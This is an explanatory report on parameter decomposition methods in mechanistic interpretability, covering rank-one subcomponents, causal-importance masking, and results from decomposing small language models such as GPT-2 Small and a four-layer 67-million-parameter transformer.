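# What parameter decomposition has found in small language models

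## What does it mean to decompose a language model's weights?

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for taking apart a trained neural network. A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training, and in a language model nearly all of them sit in large matrices. A parameter decomposition rewrites each matrix as a sum of many much simpler matrices, so that the model needs only a few of these simpler matrices on any one input. Researchers hope that each piece does a job a person can describe. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) proposed the first such method. Sixteen months later, the same line of research produced a decomposition of a whole language model, though a very small one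 by current standards.

### The parts of a small transformer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers. The most important one for this report has four layers and about 67 million parameters, and its dimensions make a convenient example. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, so that they could decompose it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

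The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, and an embedding matrix holds a vector of 768 numbers for each one. The model first looks up the vector for every token in the text. It then keeps a running vector at each position, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token at each position by taking the inner product of that position's vector with the token's embedding vector. This model uses the same embedding matrix for input and output. A standard formula then turns the scores into next-token probabilities.

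Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. The query and key matrices turn the residual vectors into queries and keys, and a position attends strongly to an earlier one when its query has a large inner product with the earlier position's key. The value matrix determines what information moves from the earlier position to the later one, and the output matrix adds it to the later position's residual stream. Each layer has six attention "heads" that do this in parallel, each with its own 128-number share of the queries, keys and values. The MLP then processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, called "neurons", a fixed nonlinear function transforms each one, and a second matrix reduces the result to 768 numbers. Each layer therefore has six weight matrices, four for attention and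 two for the MLP, and the model has 24.

Two measures of prediction come up often, cross-entropy loss and KL divergence. Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, averaged over a lot of text. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69 nats. KL divergence compares two predicted distributions, P and Q, by summing P × ln(P/Q) over all possible next tokens. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it does not depend on which token actually came next. Since a decomposition should reproduce the original network (the "target model"), including its mistakes, training reduces the KL divergence from the target model's predictions. Cross-entropy loss is then used to check how good a language model the reproduction still is.

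### Rank-one pieces

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The simplest matrix that does anything at all is a rank-one matrix, the product uvᵀ of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ. Applied to x it gives u(v·x): the inner product of x with v, which is a single number, times the fixed vector u. In the field's shorthand the piece "reads from" the direction v and "writes to" the direction u, and anything in x at right angles to v has no effect on it. A rank-one piece of one weight matrix is a subcomponent, and a decomposition of the matrix has the form

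W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ.

Each subcomponent is much simpler than the full matrix. A 768-by-768 attention matrix has 589,824 entries, but two vectors of 768 numbers, 1,536 in total, are enough to describe one of its subcomponents.

Anyone can write a matrix as such a sum; the trouble is that there are infinitely many ways of doing it. The textbook choice, singular value decomposition, gives no more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, keeps all their read directions at right angles, and takes no account of what the rest of the network does with the result. Neural networks, however, appear to store more features in a vector than the vector has dimensions, a phenomenon known as superposition. Parameter decomposition therefore allows more subcomponents than rows or columns, and it selects among the possible sums by how the pieces affect the model's final output. In the version that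 Bushnaq and colleagues use, the pieces have to meet four aims:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- On any one input, the model needs as few pieces as possible to produce its output.
- Every set of pieces that contains the needed ones is enough to produce that output, whichever others come along with them.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The first aim, that the pieces add up to the original weights, is easy to meet. For each matrix W, Bushnaq and colleagues keep a remainder, the difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents, so the subcomponents and the remainder always add up to exactly W. They penalise the remainder's size and treat it as something the model should never need. The second and third aims are harder to meet because they depend on what it means for a model to "need" a piece.

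### Causal importance and masks

The definition rests on ablation, which means removing a piece wholly or partly and observing the change in output. If a model can lose a piece on some input with no change in its output, it does not need that piece there. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turned this into a score, the causal importance g, which runs from 0 to 1. Each subcomponent has its own g for each input (in a language model, for each token position), and the score sets a limit on how much of the piece a test may remove. In a test run one multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

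m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r may be, and the piece stays whole. If g is 0, the mask can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 0.3 may lose up to 70 percent of its strength. The requirement is that the model's output stay close to the original for every choice of r, with all the pieces in all the matrices free to vary at once.

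Researchers can't test every choice of r, so they test particular ones. Causal-importance masking sets every r to zero, which makes each mask equal to its causal importance. Stochastic masking draws each r at random. Adversarial masking chooses r by gradient ascent to damage the output as much as possible within the limits.

Measuring g directly would also require trying an unmanageable number of ablations, so a second network learns to predict it while the subcomponents are still in training. This network is penalized for every score above zero and for the KL divergence on the masked runs, which rises when the scores let the test remove something that mattered. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of these researchers now work, compares the procedure to Jenga, in which players pull blocks out of a tower that has to stay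 standing.

Causal importance is therefore an estimate, and it can be wrong. For the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated it with an eight-layer transformer that takes in the activations entering all 24 matrices, at later positions in the text as well as earlier ones. By its published dimensions, this transformer's layers hold about 400 million parameters, six times as many as the target model. So although the subcomponents are simple, the estimates of which ones matter at a given token come from a large network that nobody has decomposed.

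A subcomponent can also have a low score and still be active. The activations entering a matrix may align closely with the subcomponent's read direction, so that it writes a good deal into the residual stream, but later layers may then suppress the effect. Researchers call the strength of this alignment "subcomponent activation".

### A worked example, and two pieces that cancel

Take a model that consists of a single two-by-two matrix, so that the output of the matrix is the output of the model. Write e₁ for the vector (1,0) and e₂ for (0,1), and let

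W = 2e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ.

This matrix doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. On the input (1,0), the first piece gives (2,0) and the second gives (0,0), because the second coordinate is 0. Removing any fraction of the second piece leaves the total output at (2,0), so its causal importance on this input is 0. Halving the first piece changes the output to (1,0), so its causal importance is 1. On the input (0,1) the scores swap, and on (1,1) both pieces have a causal importance of 1.

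We can add two more pieces, B = e₂e₁ᵀ and C = −e₂e₁ᵀ. They sum to zero, so the four pieces still add up exactly to W. On the input (1,0), B outputs (0,1) and C outputs (0,−1). If b is the mask on B and c is the mask on C, the total output is (2, b − c). Removing both B and C leaves the correct output, (2,0), but removing only C gives (2,1) and removing only B gives (2,−1).

If the test switched off all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once, B and C would pass with scores of 0. They fail the stricter test because the masks b and c may differ. The largest error the masks permit in the second coordinate is 1 minus the smaller of the two scores, and this error is 0 only if both scores are 1. So B and C both count as needed on (1,0), and the model needs three pieces where one would do. The penalty on causal importance is therefore higher for this decomposition than for the one without B and C,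 so training tends to remove them.

The same example shows why the choice of masks matters. Suppose that B and C wrongly have scores of 0. The second coordinate is then off by one third on average when b and c are drawn at random, but by 1 in the worst case. Because random tests can greatly understate a fault, the latest method searches for damaging masks during training as well as drawing masks at random.

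Bushnaq and colleagues defend the strict rule with a more extreme case. Each text x in the training data gets its own piece, which reproduces the model's output on x and has a causal importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other text. One last piece, with a causal importance of 0 on every text, makes the sum equal the model's weights. Each text then needs exactly one piece, and the reconstruction is perfect. But this decomposition is a lookup table that could be built without examining the model's internals, so it doesn't explain how the model works. The strict rule excludes it because the pieces made for other texts would interfere with the output when a test switched them on.

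The strict rule also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of pieces accounts for the output on one text and another set accounts for the output on a second, then under this rule the two sets together account for both outputs. Explanations of single predictions could therefore add up to an explanation of the model. Without the rule, combining two good explanations might produce one that fits neither text.

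The remaining requirement, simplicity, is enforced mostly by restricting the pieces to rank one, but this doesn't always prevent unrelated pieces from merging. If two pieces write to the same direction u and read from different directions v and w, their sum is u(v + w)ᵀ, which also has rank one. When no input needs both, the model uses one piece per input whether they are separate or merged, so the penalty on causal importance doesn't discourage merging them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mergers: some subcomponents appeared to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming activations lay along the read direction or opposite to it. They added a penalty that grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often the model uses a piece, so that two rarely used pieces receive a smaller total penalty than one piece used twice as often. They don't claim that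 this is the right measure of simplicity, and say that a principled one is still missing.

Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, but a mechanism may span several. An attention pattern, for example, depends on both the query and key matrices. A group of subcomponents thought to form one mechanism is called a component. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a procedure for grouping subcomponents but seldom used it, because they could usually interpret each one on its own.

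### Weights rather than activations

Better-known interpretability tools decompose activations, the vectors that pass through a model, rather than the matrices that act on them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder is a wide, sparse substitute for an MLP layer, trained to imitate the layer's output. Both have found many interpretable directions, but a transcoder has new weights and a different formula from the layer it replaces, so it is hard to infer from it what the model's own weights do. Goodfire likens this to studying a program through its runtime variables without seeing the source code. Braun and colleagues also argue that if a layer applies just one linear map, a transcoder can keep improving its score by learning more, increasingly specialised units, whereas requiring the pieces to add up to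 the original weights limits this growth. Both arguments come from developers of parameter decomposition, and the distinction between the methods is less sharp than they suggest. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, count the transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition, though their formulation does not require the pieces to add up to the weights.

### From toy models to language models

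In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method of January 2025, each component was a full set of values for every weight in the network, rather than the rank-one pieces used later. A hundred components therefore took about a hundred times the memory of the model. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much every component contributed, kept a preset number of the top ones, and trained those to reproduce the output. Braun and colleagues tried it on three toy models, tiny networks built so that the researchers knew the right answer beforehand. One squeezed several input features into fewer dimensions, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the last spread such computations over two layers. APD found the expected mechanisms with small errors. But Braun and colleagues said it was suitable only for toy models, because it needed so many computing resources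 and often took extensive tuning to reach the correct solution.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) followed in June 2025. It introduced the rank-one subcomponents, replaced the gradient estimates with learned causal importances, and tested these with random masks, so researchers no longer had to fix in advance how many pieces an input should use. It also introduced the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey ran SPD on the same kinds of toy model, plus two harder ones that APD could not decompose. The correct decomposition was known for all of these toy models, but it isn't known for a real language model, which changes what we can conclude from a successful decomposition.

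Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) is the version that has been applied to a full language model. Its paper is dated April 2026, and Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the publication date as 5 May. VPD keeps the core of SPD and adds the search for damaging masks and the penalty on frequent use.

Three other groups, one of which shares authors with this line of work, have worked on models trained on real text. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduced L3D, which takes pairs of inputs and computes the gradient that shows how a small change in the weights would move the output on one input towards the output on the other. It then looks for a set of weight directions such that any of these gradients can be rebuilt from just a few of them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and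 Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers by giving the causal importance function access to the other tokens in the text, and tried it on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI. Cao and colleagues tie each weight piece to a feature in the activations, and train the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to instead of the output of the whole model.

"Decomposition" means different things for different methods. Neither L3D nor the method of Cao and colleagues requires the pieces to add up to the weights, and neither trains them so that arbitrary combinations can be removed. VPD's "whole model" decomposition leaves out the embedding matrix, which is the larger part of a network this small. The 24 matrices it did decompose hold about 28 million of the 67 million parameters.

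| Date | Work | Model | Text used | Share of the model covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Chrisman and colleagues (L3D) | tiny-stories-8M | Short children's stories | One attention block |
| November 2025 | Christensen and Smith (adapted SPD) | GPT-2 Small | Two sentences | Part of the model; a single layer, according to Bushnaq and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Bushnaq and colleagues (VPD) | Four-layer model, 67 million parameters | Part of the Pile | All 24 attention and MLP matrices; no embeddings |
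| September 2026 | Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | OpenWebText, a collection of web pages | All 72 attention and MLP matrices |
| September 2026 | Cao and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B | The Pile | One matrix in each |

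## What did the first attempts, in 2025, recover?

Two groups tried to decompose the weights of trained language models in 2025. In April, Chrisman and colleagues found 100 directions in the weights of one attention block of a tiny story-writing model. In November, Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences about athletes. Both groups found pieces that appear to mean something, but it is harder to tell how far those pieces describe the models.

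### Decomposing gradients

L3D, the method of Chrisman and colleagues, works on gradients rather than on the weights themselves. A gradient has one number per weight, and each number gives the rate at which some quantity changes as that weight changes. The quantity here is the divergence between the model's output on one text and its output on another. L3D learns its weight directions, which the paper calls subnetworks, by repeating these steps:

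1. Pair each text in a batch with a second text chosen at random, and treat the output on the second text as a fixed reference.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence between the two outputs. For a language model the divergence is the KL divergence.
3. Multiply the gradient by a learned matrix V_in, which gives one number for each subnetwork.
4. Keep the largest 10 percent of these numbers across the batch, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.
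5. Multiply what remains by a second learned matrix, V_out, whose columns are the subnetworks. The result is an attempt to rebuild the original gradient.
6. Adjust both matrices to shrink the error, which is the length of the difference between the two gradients divided by the length of the original.

The reasoning is that a weight change that doesn't affect the output for a given text adds nothing to that text's gradient. If different texts rely on different parts of the weights, a few directions from a shared set should be enough to reconstruct each text's gradient.

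Chrisman and colleagues considered two other reference outputs. A uniform distribution would have favoured subnetworks that push outputs to extremes, and an average over many outputs might have hidden real correlations between those outputs. All three options gave reasonable results in early prototypes on toy models, though the group did not compare them rigorously.

The two-by-two matrix from the previous section, W = 2e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, illustrates what L3D finds. Suppose the only inputs are (1,0) and (0,1), so the only outputs are (2,0) and (0,1), and let the divergence be half the squared distance between outputs. For an input x and a reference output y, the gradient is then (Wx − y)xᵀ. If each input's reference is the other input's output, the gradient is (2e₁ − e₂)e₁ᵀ for (1,0) and (e₂ − 2e₁)e₂ᵀ for (0,1). Two subnetworks, one along each gradient, reconstruct both gradients perfectly, and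 each input needs only one of them. Moving W along the first subnetwork changes the output on (1,0) but not on (0,1).

But these two directions do not add up to W, however they are rescaled. They are changes to the weights that would move one output towards or away from another, whereas a subcomponent in the later methods is part of the model's existing weights.

To save memory, L3D uses Tucker decomposition, which writes a large array as a small core multiplied by thin factor matrices. A subnetwork's share of a single weight matrix has the form AGBᵀ, where G is the core and A and B are the factor matrices. In the language-model experiment, G was 25 by 25, so the share could have any rank up to 25. Each subnetwork also covered all four attention matrices, which makes it closer to a component than to a rank-one subcomponent.

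### One attention block of a story-writing model

The target model, tiny-stories-8M, has about 8 million parameters. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention block, along with the output bias, into 100 subnetworks. This was probably block 4. Their list of settings has block 4 for this model and block 7 for an image model they also decomposed, but the numbers are the other way round in the main text. They picked a middle layer, hoping to avoid subnetworks that simply track the current or next token.

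They trained on 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each. For each subnetwork, they then ranked 10,000 new texts by how much the subnetwork contributed to the text's gradient, averaged over ten reference outputs. For the top five texts, they listed the next tokens whose scores would change fastest if the weights moved along the subnetwork. Some of the results are below, with the share of training inputs on which L3D used each subnetwork.

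| Subnetwork | Share of inputs | How the top texts end | Next tokens most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2% | "Thank" | "you" |
| 84 | 1% | "a little girl named", "a little boy named" | "Lily", "Sara", "Tom" |
| 39 | 8% | "didn't", "does not" | "know", "want", "like" |
| 46 | 6% | "Lily was so", "Timmy was so" | "excited", "proud" |
| 24 | 6% | "a little girl named Lily." | "She", "He" |
| 60 | 5% | Nothing obvious in common | "forth", "I", "harder" |

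Chrisman and colleagues judged that most of the 100 subnetworks corresponded to something a person could interpret, such as word pairs, stock phrases, points of grammar, or a subject from earlier in the sentence. They did not count or name the exceptions, and they left readers to label the full set. Subnetworks 49, 60 and 85 are plausible exceptions. The top texts for 60 include ones ending in "move back and", "looked everywhere for her cup," and "You were not wise.", and it's hard to see what these share.

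The subnetworks in the full list also overlap a good deal. The top texts for five of them (8, 19, 63, 65 and 97) nearly all end in "did", "do" or "does", with "not" as the most affected next token. Three more respond mainly to "From that", with "day" or "moment" to follow. The attention block may contribute to these phrases in several distinct ways, or L3D may have split one mechanism into several. The top texts alone aren't enough to tell which.

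These lists are also hard to read as accounts of attention. Attention moves information between positions, but "you" is easy to predict from "Thank" without using any earlier word. The list for subnetwork 59 shows when a change along that direction would matter, not which positions the block attends to or what it copies. Subnetwork 24 is more suggestive, because choosing between "She" and "He" after "a little girl named Lily." requires information from further back, but nobody traced how the block obtains it.

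By the formula used in training, the part of the gradient that L3D failed to rebuild was 40 percent as long as the gradient itself. Chrisman and colleagues suggested that 100 subnetworks may have been too few, and said that they had used very little computing power and hardly any tuning. The error was lower for the image model, at 23 percent, but many of its subnetworks seemed harder to interpret.

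Chrisman and colleagues tested the effect of moving a model's weights along one subnetwork, but only in toy models. In one that packs five features into two dimensions, a step along a subnetwork mainly affected inputs with the matching feature, and a large enough step turned that feature's computation off. In another, which squares each of its inputs, large steps began to affect unrelated inputs too, though still far less than the intended ones. For the language model, they reported only the gradients behind the lists of affected tokens. These gradients describe the effect of an infinitely small step, and because the ranking ignores sign, the lists don't show whether "you" would become more or less likely.

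L3D found readable associations in one attention block of a language model, but left a sizeable part of the gradient unexplained. It included no experiment on the language model's behaviour, so it did not test whether the pieces were enough to run the model. The next study tested this, though on very little text.

### Adapting SPD to a sequence of tokens

In the original version of SPD, a small network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance from the activations at a single position. Christensen and Smith saw a problem with using this method on text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more than the first for understanding "manager". If the two have the same activations, the network has to give both the same score, even though attention may draw on only one of them.

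To solve this, they put a very small attention layer, with one head, in front of the estimating networks. This layer mixes information from all the tokens, together with their relative and absolute positions. Each subcomponent has its own small network, which takes the layer's output joined to the original activations and estimates the subcomponent's importance. The extra layer slowed training from ten steps per second to six on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and slowed it less on short ones.

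However, the GPT-2 experiment probably did not use this attention-based function. The published settings list it for a toy model of induction, where the same paper recovered the expected circuit. For GPT-2 Small, they list the "vector" option, in which the estimate depends on the activation vector at one position. This estimate can still use some context, because the activations inside a trained transformer already carry it.

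### The two sentences

In the GPT-2 experiment, Christensen and Smith wanted to know whether they could study a model's behaviour on a handful of examples without decomposing everything it does. They trained their decomposition of GPT-2 Small for 20,000 steps on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model predicts the last word of both correctly. For comparison, Cao and colleagues trained their 2026 decomposition of the same model on 2 billion tokens.

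With so little data, the decomposition can produce the right output by replacing the model's mechanism with a new one. In a run on only "Tiger Woods plays golf", for example, a few rank-one pieces in the last layer could write the direction for "golf" straight into the residual stream. Every piece in the earlier layers could then have an importance near zero, so the output would be right with very few active pieces. Requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights does not prevent this, because the many pieces with no role in the sentence can make up the difference. On a large dataset this solution would fail, because the pieces that write "golf" would spoil the predictions on other texts.

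Christensen and Smith often saw a version of this in practice. The last layer kept more active pieces than it should have needed, and the others became very sparse. To counter it they added partial reconstruction losses. At each step they picked a random subset of the decomposed layers, replaced only those with their masked pieces, and left the original weights everywhere else:

L = KL( f(x | masked pieces in the chosen layers, original weights elsewhere), f(x | original weights) ).

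They used two versions of the partial loss, one with causal-importance masking and one with stochastic masking. If the decomposition relied on an invented shortcut in the last layer, it would do badly whenever the original last layer was used instead, because that layer was trained on the inputs that the model's real earlier layers produce. The shortcut might also be incompatible with the original weights around it. The partial losses were weighted a hundred times as heavily as the versions that replaced everything at once, so they dominated the reconstruction part of training.

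The final decomposition had 96 active subcomponents across the two sentences. Christensen and Smith describe this as a 99 percent reduction in size compared with the whole model. The subcomponents did more than predict the sports, because training covered every position in the sentences, not just the last.

Christensen and Smith also warn against taking 96 as a full count of the machinery involved. If an attention head has no active query or key pieces, all its attention scores are zero, so it weights every visible position equally. If its value and output pieces are still active, it copies an average of the information at those positions. A head can therefore move information without adding any query or key pieces to the count. For this reason, they did not compare their figure with the results of pruning, where researchers delete parts of a network outright.

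Christensen and Smith probably decomposed several layers of GPT-2 Small, including the first and the last, but neither the main text nor the appendix of their paper lists them. They describe the last layer staying dense while "the other layers" became sparse, and the partial losses make sense only if there were several decomposed layers to choose from. Bushnaq and colleagues instead describe the work as applying SPD to "a single layer". This may be partly because SPD papers sometimes use "layer" for a single weight matrix.

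Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that no one who applied SPD had tested the resulting pieces with adversarial masks. The 96 pieces could therefore contain faults that random masks were unlikely to expose, like the cancelling pair in the previous section.

### Pieces for Bryant and Woods

Most of the paper's analysis concerns three subcomponents in the MLP of layer 0, the first layer. Two were active only in the basketball sentence, at the tokens "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant". One was active only in the golf sentence, at "Woods".

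To test them, Christensen and Smith went back to the original GPT-2 Small and suppressed the corresponding directions in its weights:

W ← W − Σₖ (ûₖᵀ W v̂ₖ) ûₖ v̂ₖᵀ.

Here v̂ₖ is the read direction of piece k and ûₖ is its write direction, both scaled to length one. The number ûₖᵀWv̂ₖ measures how much of an input along v̂ₖ the full matrix W sends to ûₖ. For a single piece, the formula sets this number to zero and leaves the rest of W unchanged. The amount removed depends on the full matrix, not just on the piece, so this differs from subtracting the piece itself.

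Suppressing the "Woods" direction greatly lowered the probability of "golf" and had little effect on the basketball sentence. The probability of "basketball" fell most when both the "obe" and "Bryant" directions were suppressed. Christensen and Smith think the two cases differ because "Kobe" suggests basketball even without a surname, whereas "Tiger" is usually not a person's name at all. Their guess is sensible but rests on one pair of athletes.

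They then checked for wider damage with 100 short factual sentences generated by GPT-5, such as "The Taj Mahal is in India", and found unrelated facts largely unaffected. This rules out one simple explanation, that the suppression just breaks the model. But the test was easy to pass. None of the thirty sentences printed in the appendix contains "Kobe", "Bryant" or "Woods". Pieces that respond to these tokens would have little effect on such sentences, whether they encode a sport, a person or only a spelling. The printed sentences include a tennis player, a sprinter and a footballer, but no other golfer or basketball player.

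The last check reversed the question. After the suppression, GPT-2 Small still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is.." with "Tiger Woods". Christensen and Smith conclude that they had removed only the step from athlete to sport, which fits earlier findings that language models store the two directions of a fact separately. A simpler explanation also fits the result. The suppressed piece responds to "Woods" in the input, and the reversed prompt does not contain that name, so the piece had nothing to respond to.

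### Does the first MLP store the sport?

Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where GPT-2 Small stores these facts, and that some facts originate as early as the first MLP. Earlier research had pointed to layers nearer the middle of a network. Much of that research relied on causal tracing, in which researchers add noise to the name in a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore the clean activations in one place at a time to see where this brings the answer back.

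A successful edit is known to be weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. They used causal tracing to estimate where each fact was stored, then edited various layers to replace the fact with a false one. The edits worked at almost every layer they tried. On a scale where 100 percent means that the model fully adopts the false answer, the average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tried except the last.

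Edit success was also almost unrelated to the tracing results. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, the two were slightly negatively correlated (−0.13). A successful edit in a given layer is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit.

Christensen and Smith know of this result and confirm it in GPT-2 Small. Causal tracing on their two sentences suggested that the facts could be edited in any MLP from layer 0 to layer 5. When they zeroed the entire MLP layer where an edit works best, the model could still complete the sentence about Bryant, so the fact could not have been stored only in that layer. Zeroing the layer 0 MLP took the probability of "basketball" to zero, but they note that this "simply destroys the model", so the test doesn't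 show whether the fact is stored there.

The main experiment suppressed an association instead of overwriting it, which gives stronger evidence of what the model was using. Overwriting adds a new association, which can work even in a layer that had no part in the old one. Suppression adds nothing, so if weakening a connection in layer 0 lowers the probability of "golf", the unmodified model was using that connection, or at least something close to it.

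But the model could use a connection without storing the fact in it. The first MLP may help to turn the tokens "Tiger" and "Woods" into a representation of the person, which later layers then link to golf. Suppressing that step would also lower the probability of "golf". One could distinguish these possibilities by asking the edited model other things about Woods, such as his nationality. Those answers should get worse if the piece identifies the person, but not if it stores only the sport. Christensen and Smith report no such test. Their evidence supports the claim that these pieces contribute to the prediction early on, but does not establish that the fact originates there.

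### What two sentences leave open

Decomposing on so little text has a more general problem, even if the pieces are entirely accurate for the two sentences. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that activations on a narrow dataset occupy only a small part of the space they occupy in ordinary use. The data constrain the pieces only within that part, so the pieces' read directions are arbitrary outside it.

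The same two-by-two matrix W makes the problem easy to see. Suppose we decompose it using only the input (1,0), for which the correct output is (2,0). The natural pieces are 2e₁e₁ᵀ and e₂e₂ᵀ. But consider

P = 2e₁(e₁ + 5e₂)ᵀ and Q = (e₂ − 10e₁)e₂ᵀ.

P and Q also add up to W, and each has rank one. On (1,0), P outputs (2,0) and Q outputs (0,0), so Q can have an importance of zero, and masking it by any amount leaves the output correct. No test on that input can tell this pair from the natural one. The decomposition therefore works perfectly on its training data but fails on (0,1), which that data doesn't cover. The correct output there is (0,1), but removing P gives (−10,1) and removing Q gives (10,0).

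Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a standard decomposition of a 12-layer transformer, about the size of GPT-2 Small, on two prompts that begin lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The pieces reproduced the model's behaviour on both prompts, but removing any of them had large side effects on other text. They measured these side effects near the worst case, at the 99th percentile of more than 100,000 tokens from the Pile, which is a much harsher test than 100 stock facts.

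This partly undermines the result on Bryant and Woods. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the earlier work as running unmodified parameter decomposition on isolated prompts, which overlooks the partial losses. Those losses were meant to stop the decomposition from introducing computation that the model doesn't perform on the two sentences. But they involve no other text, so they cannot fix directions that the model never uses on those sentences.

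The suppression formula gives some protection against arbitrary read directions, which subtracting a piece does not. In the example, subtracting P changes the output on (1,0) from (2,0) to (0,0) and adds an error of 10 on (0,1). Suppressing P's directions with the formula changes (2,0) only to about (1.92, 0), and the error on (0,1) is about 0.38. The formula removes no more than what W does between the two directions, so suppressing a piece with a mostly arbitrary read direction has only a weak effect on any input. Christensen and Smith saw strong effects on the sentences they targeted, so their read directions probably had a good deal to do with how GPT-2 Small processes those names. How the pieces would behave on ordinary text remains unknown.

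### Adding ordinary text

Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed targeted parameter decomposition to keep the savings of a narrow dataset without leaving the pieces arbitrary. The method trains on the target texts and ordinary text at the same time. Each weight matrix again has a remainder beyond its rank-one pieces, but here the remainder is a catch-all for everything the model doesn't need for the target texts. On those texts, adversarial masks can remove any part of the catch-all, so the pieces have to produce the output by themselves. The catch-all stays fully on for ordinary text.

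The penalty on causal importance applies to both streams but never to the catch-all, so a mechanism needed only on ordinary text ends up in the catch-all. A piece for the target texts incurs the smallest penalty if it isn't also needed on ordinary text. In the two-by-two example, adding (0,1) as ordinary text rules out P, because P outputs (10,0) on that input and the model needs P there. The natural piece, 2e₁e₁ᵀ, outputs zero on (0,1), so it avoids the extra penalty.

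On the same two Python prompts and 12-layer model, this gave 248 subcomponents. When removed, some affected only the "numpy" prompt, some only the "pandas" prompt, and the rest both. Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt eliminated that prompt's completion but barely changed predictions on other text (KL divergence below 0.01).

They also checked whether decompositions on overlapping data agree, this time using the 67-million-parameter model of Bushnaq and colleagues. A run on the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts together found 77 subcomponents. Of these, 32 had a strong match in both of the separate runs on each prompt, 18 only in the "numpy" run, 19 only in the "pandas" run, and eight in neither. Christensen and Smith did no comparable check, so it is unknown how many of their 96 pieces another run would have found.

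The approach also works on a broader target. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same model on CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, and obtained 1,638 subcomponents with about 7 percent of the computation used for the full decomposition. A model built from these subcomponents alone had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried, where its predictions were very poor. The subcomponents are clearly specific to CSS, but 0.6 is still a noticeable loss. On a geometric average, the reduced model gives the tokens the original predicts a little over half the probability that the original gives them.

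Any decomposition on a small dataset can miss mechanisms. Networks sometimes have several that do the same job, and if one is enough to reproduce the output, the others can score zero and be left out. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that this also affects full decompositions, but may be worse in theirs because the catch-all absorbs whatever is inactive. In the Bryant and Woods example, the three layer-0 pieces may be only one of several ways the network produces the sport, and two sentences would not reveal the others.

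## How many pieces does a whole small model break into?

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their four-layer model using the same broad collection of text it was trained on, which avoided the main weakness of the two-sentence experiment. The model was trained on about 52 billion tokens. They trained the decomposition on about 13 billion, in 400,000 steps of 64 passages with 512 tokens each. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents across the 24 attention and MLP matrices. By their count, 9,972 were still alive at the end of training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token position.

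Both results depend on a training process with several adjustable penalties.

### Five penalties

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the target model under random masks | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under masks chosen to do damage | 0.5 |
| Importance | Causal importances above zero | 0.0002 |
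| Frequency | Frequent use of the same subcomponent | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

The weights differ so much because the terms are on very different scales. The average squared entry of the remainder, for example, was only 0.0000024 by the end of training.

The first 400 steps only fit the subcomponents to the weights. After that, each step runs as follows:

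1. Run the target model on 64 passages and record the activations entering all 24 matrices.
2. Feed these activations to the network that predicts causal importance, which gives every subcomponent a score at every position.
3. Draw random masks within the limits that the scores allow, and measure how far the model's output moves.
4. Adjust a second set of masks by gradient ascent to increase the damage, and measure the output again.
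5. Add the other three penalties, then adjust the subcomponents and the predictor together to reduce the total.

The masks in steps 3 and 4 apply to a random selection of the matrices, from one to all 24, and the rest keep their original weights. SPD combined a run that masked everything with separate runs that masked one matrix at a time. That worked better than either alone, but here it would take 24 extra runs per step. Random selection covers both cases, and the combinations in between, in a single run.

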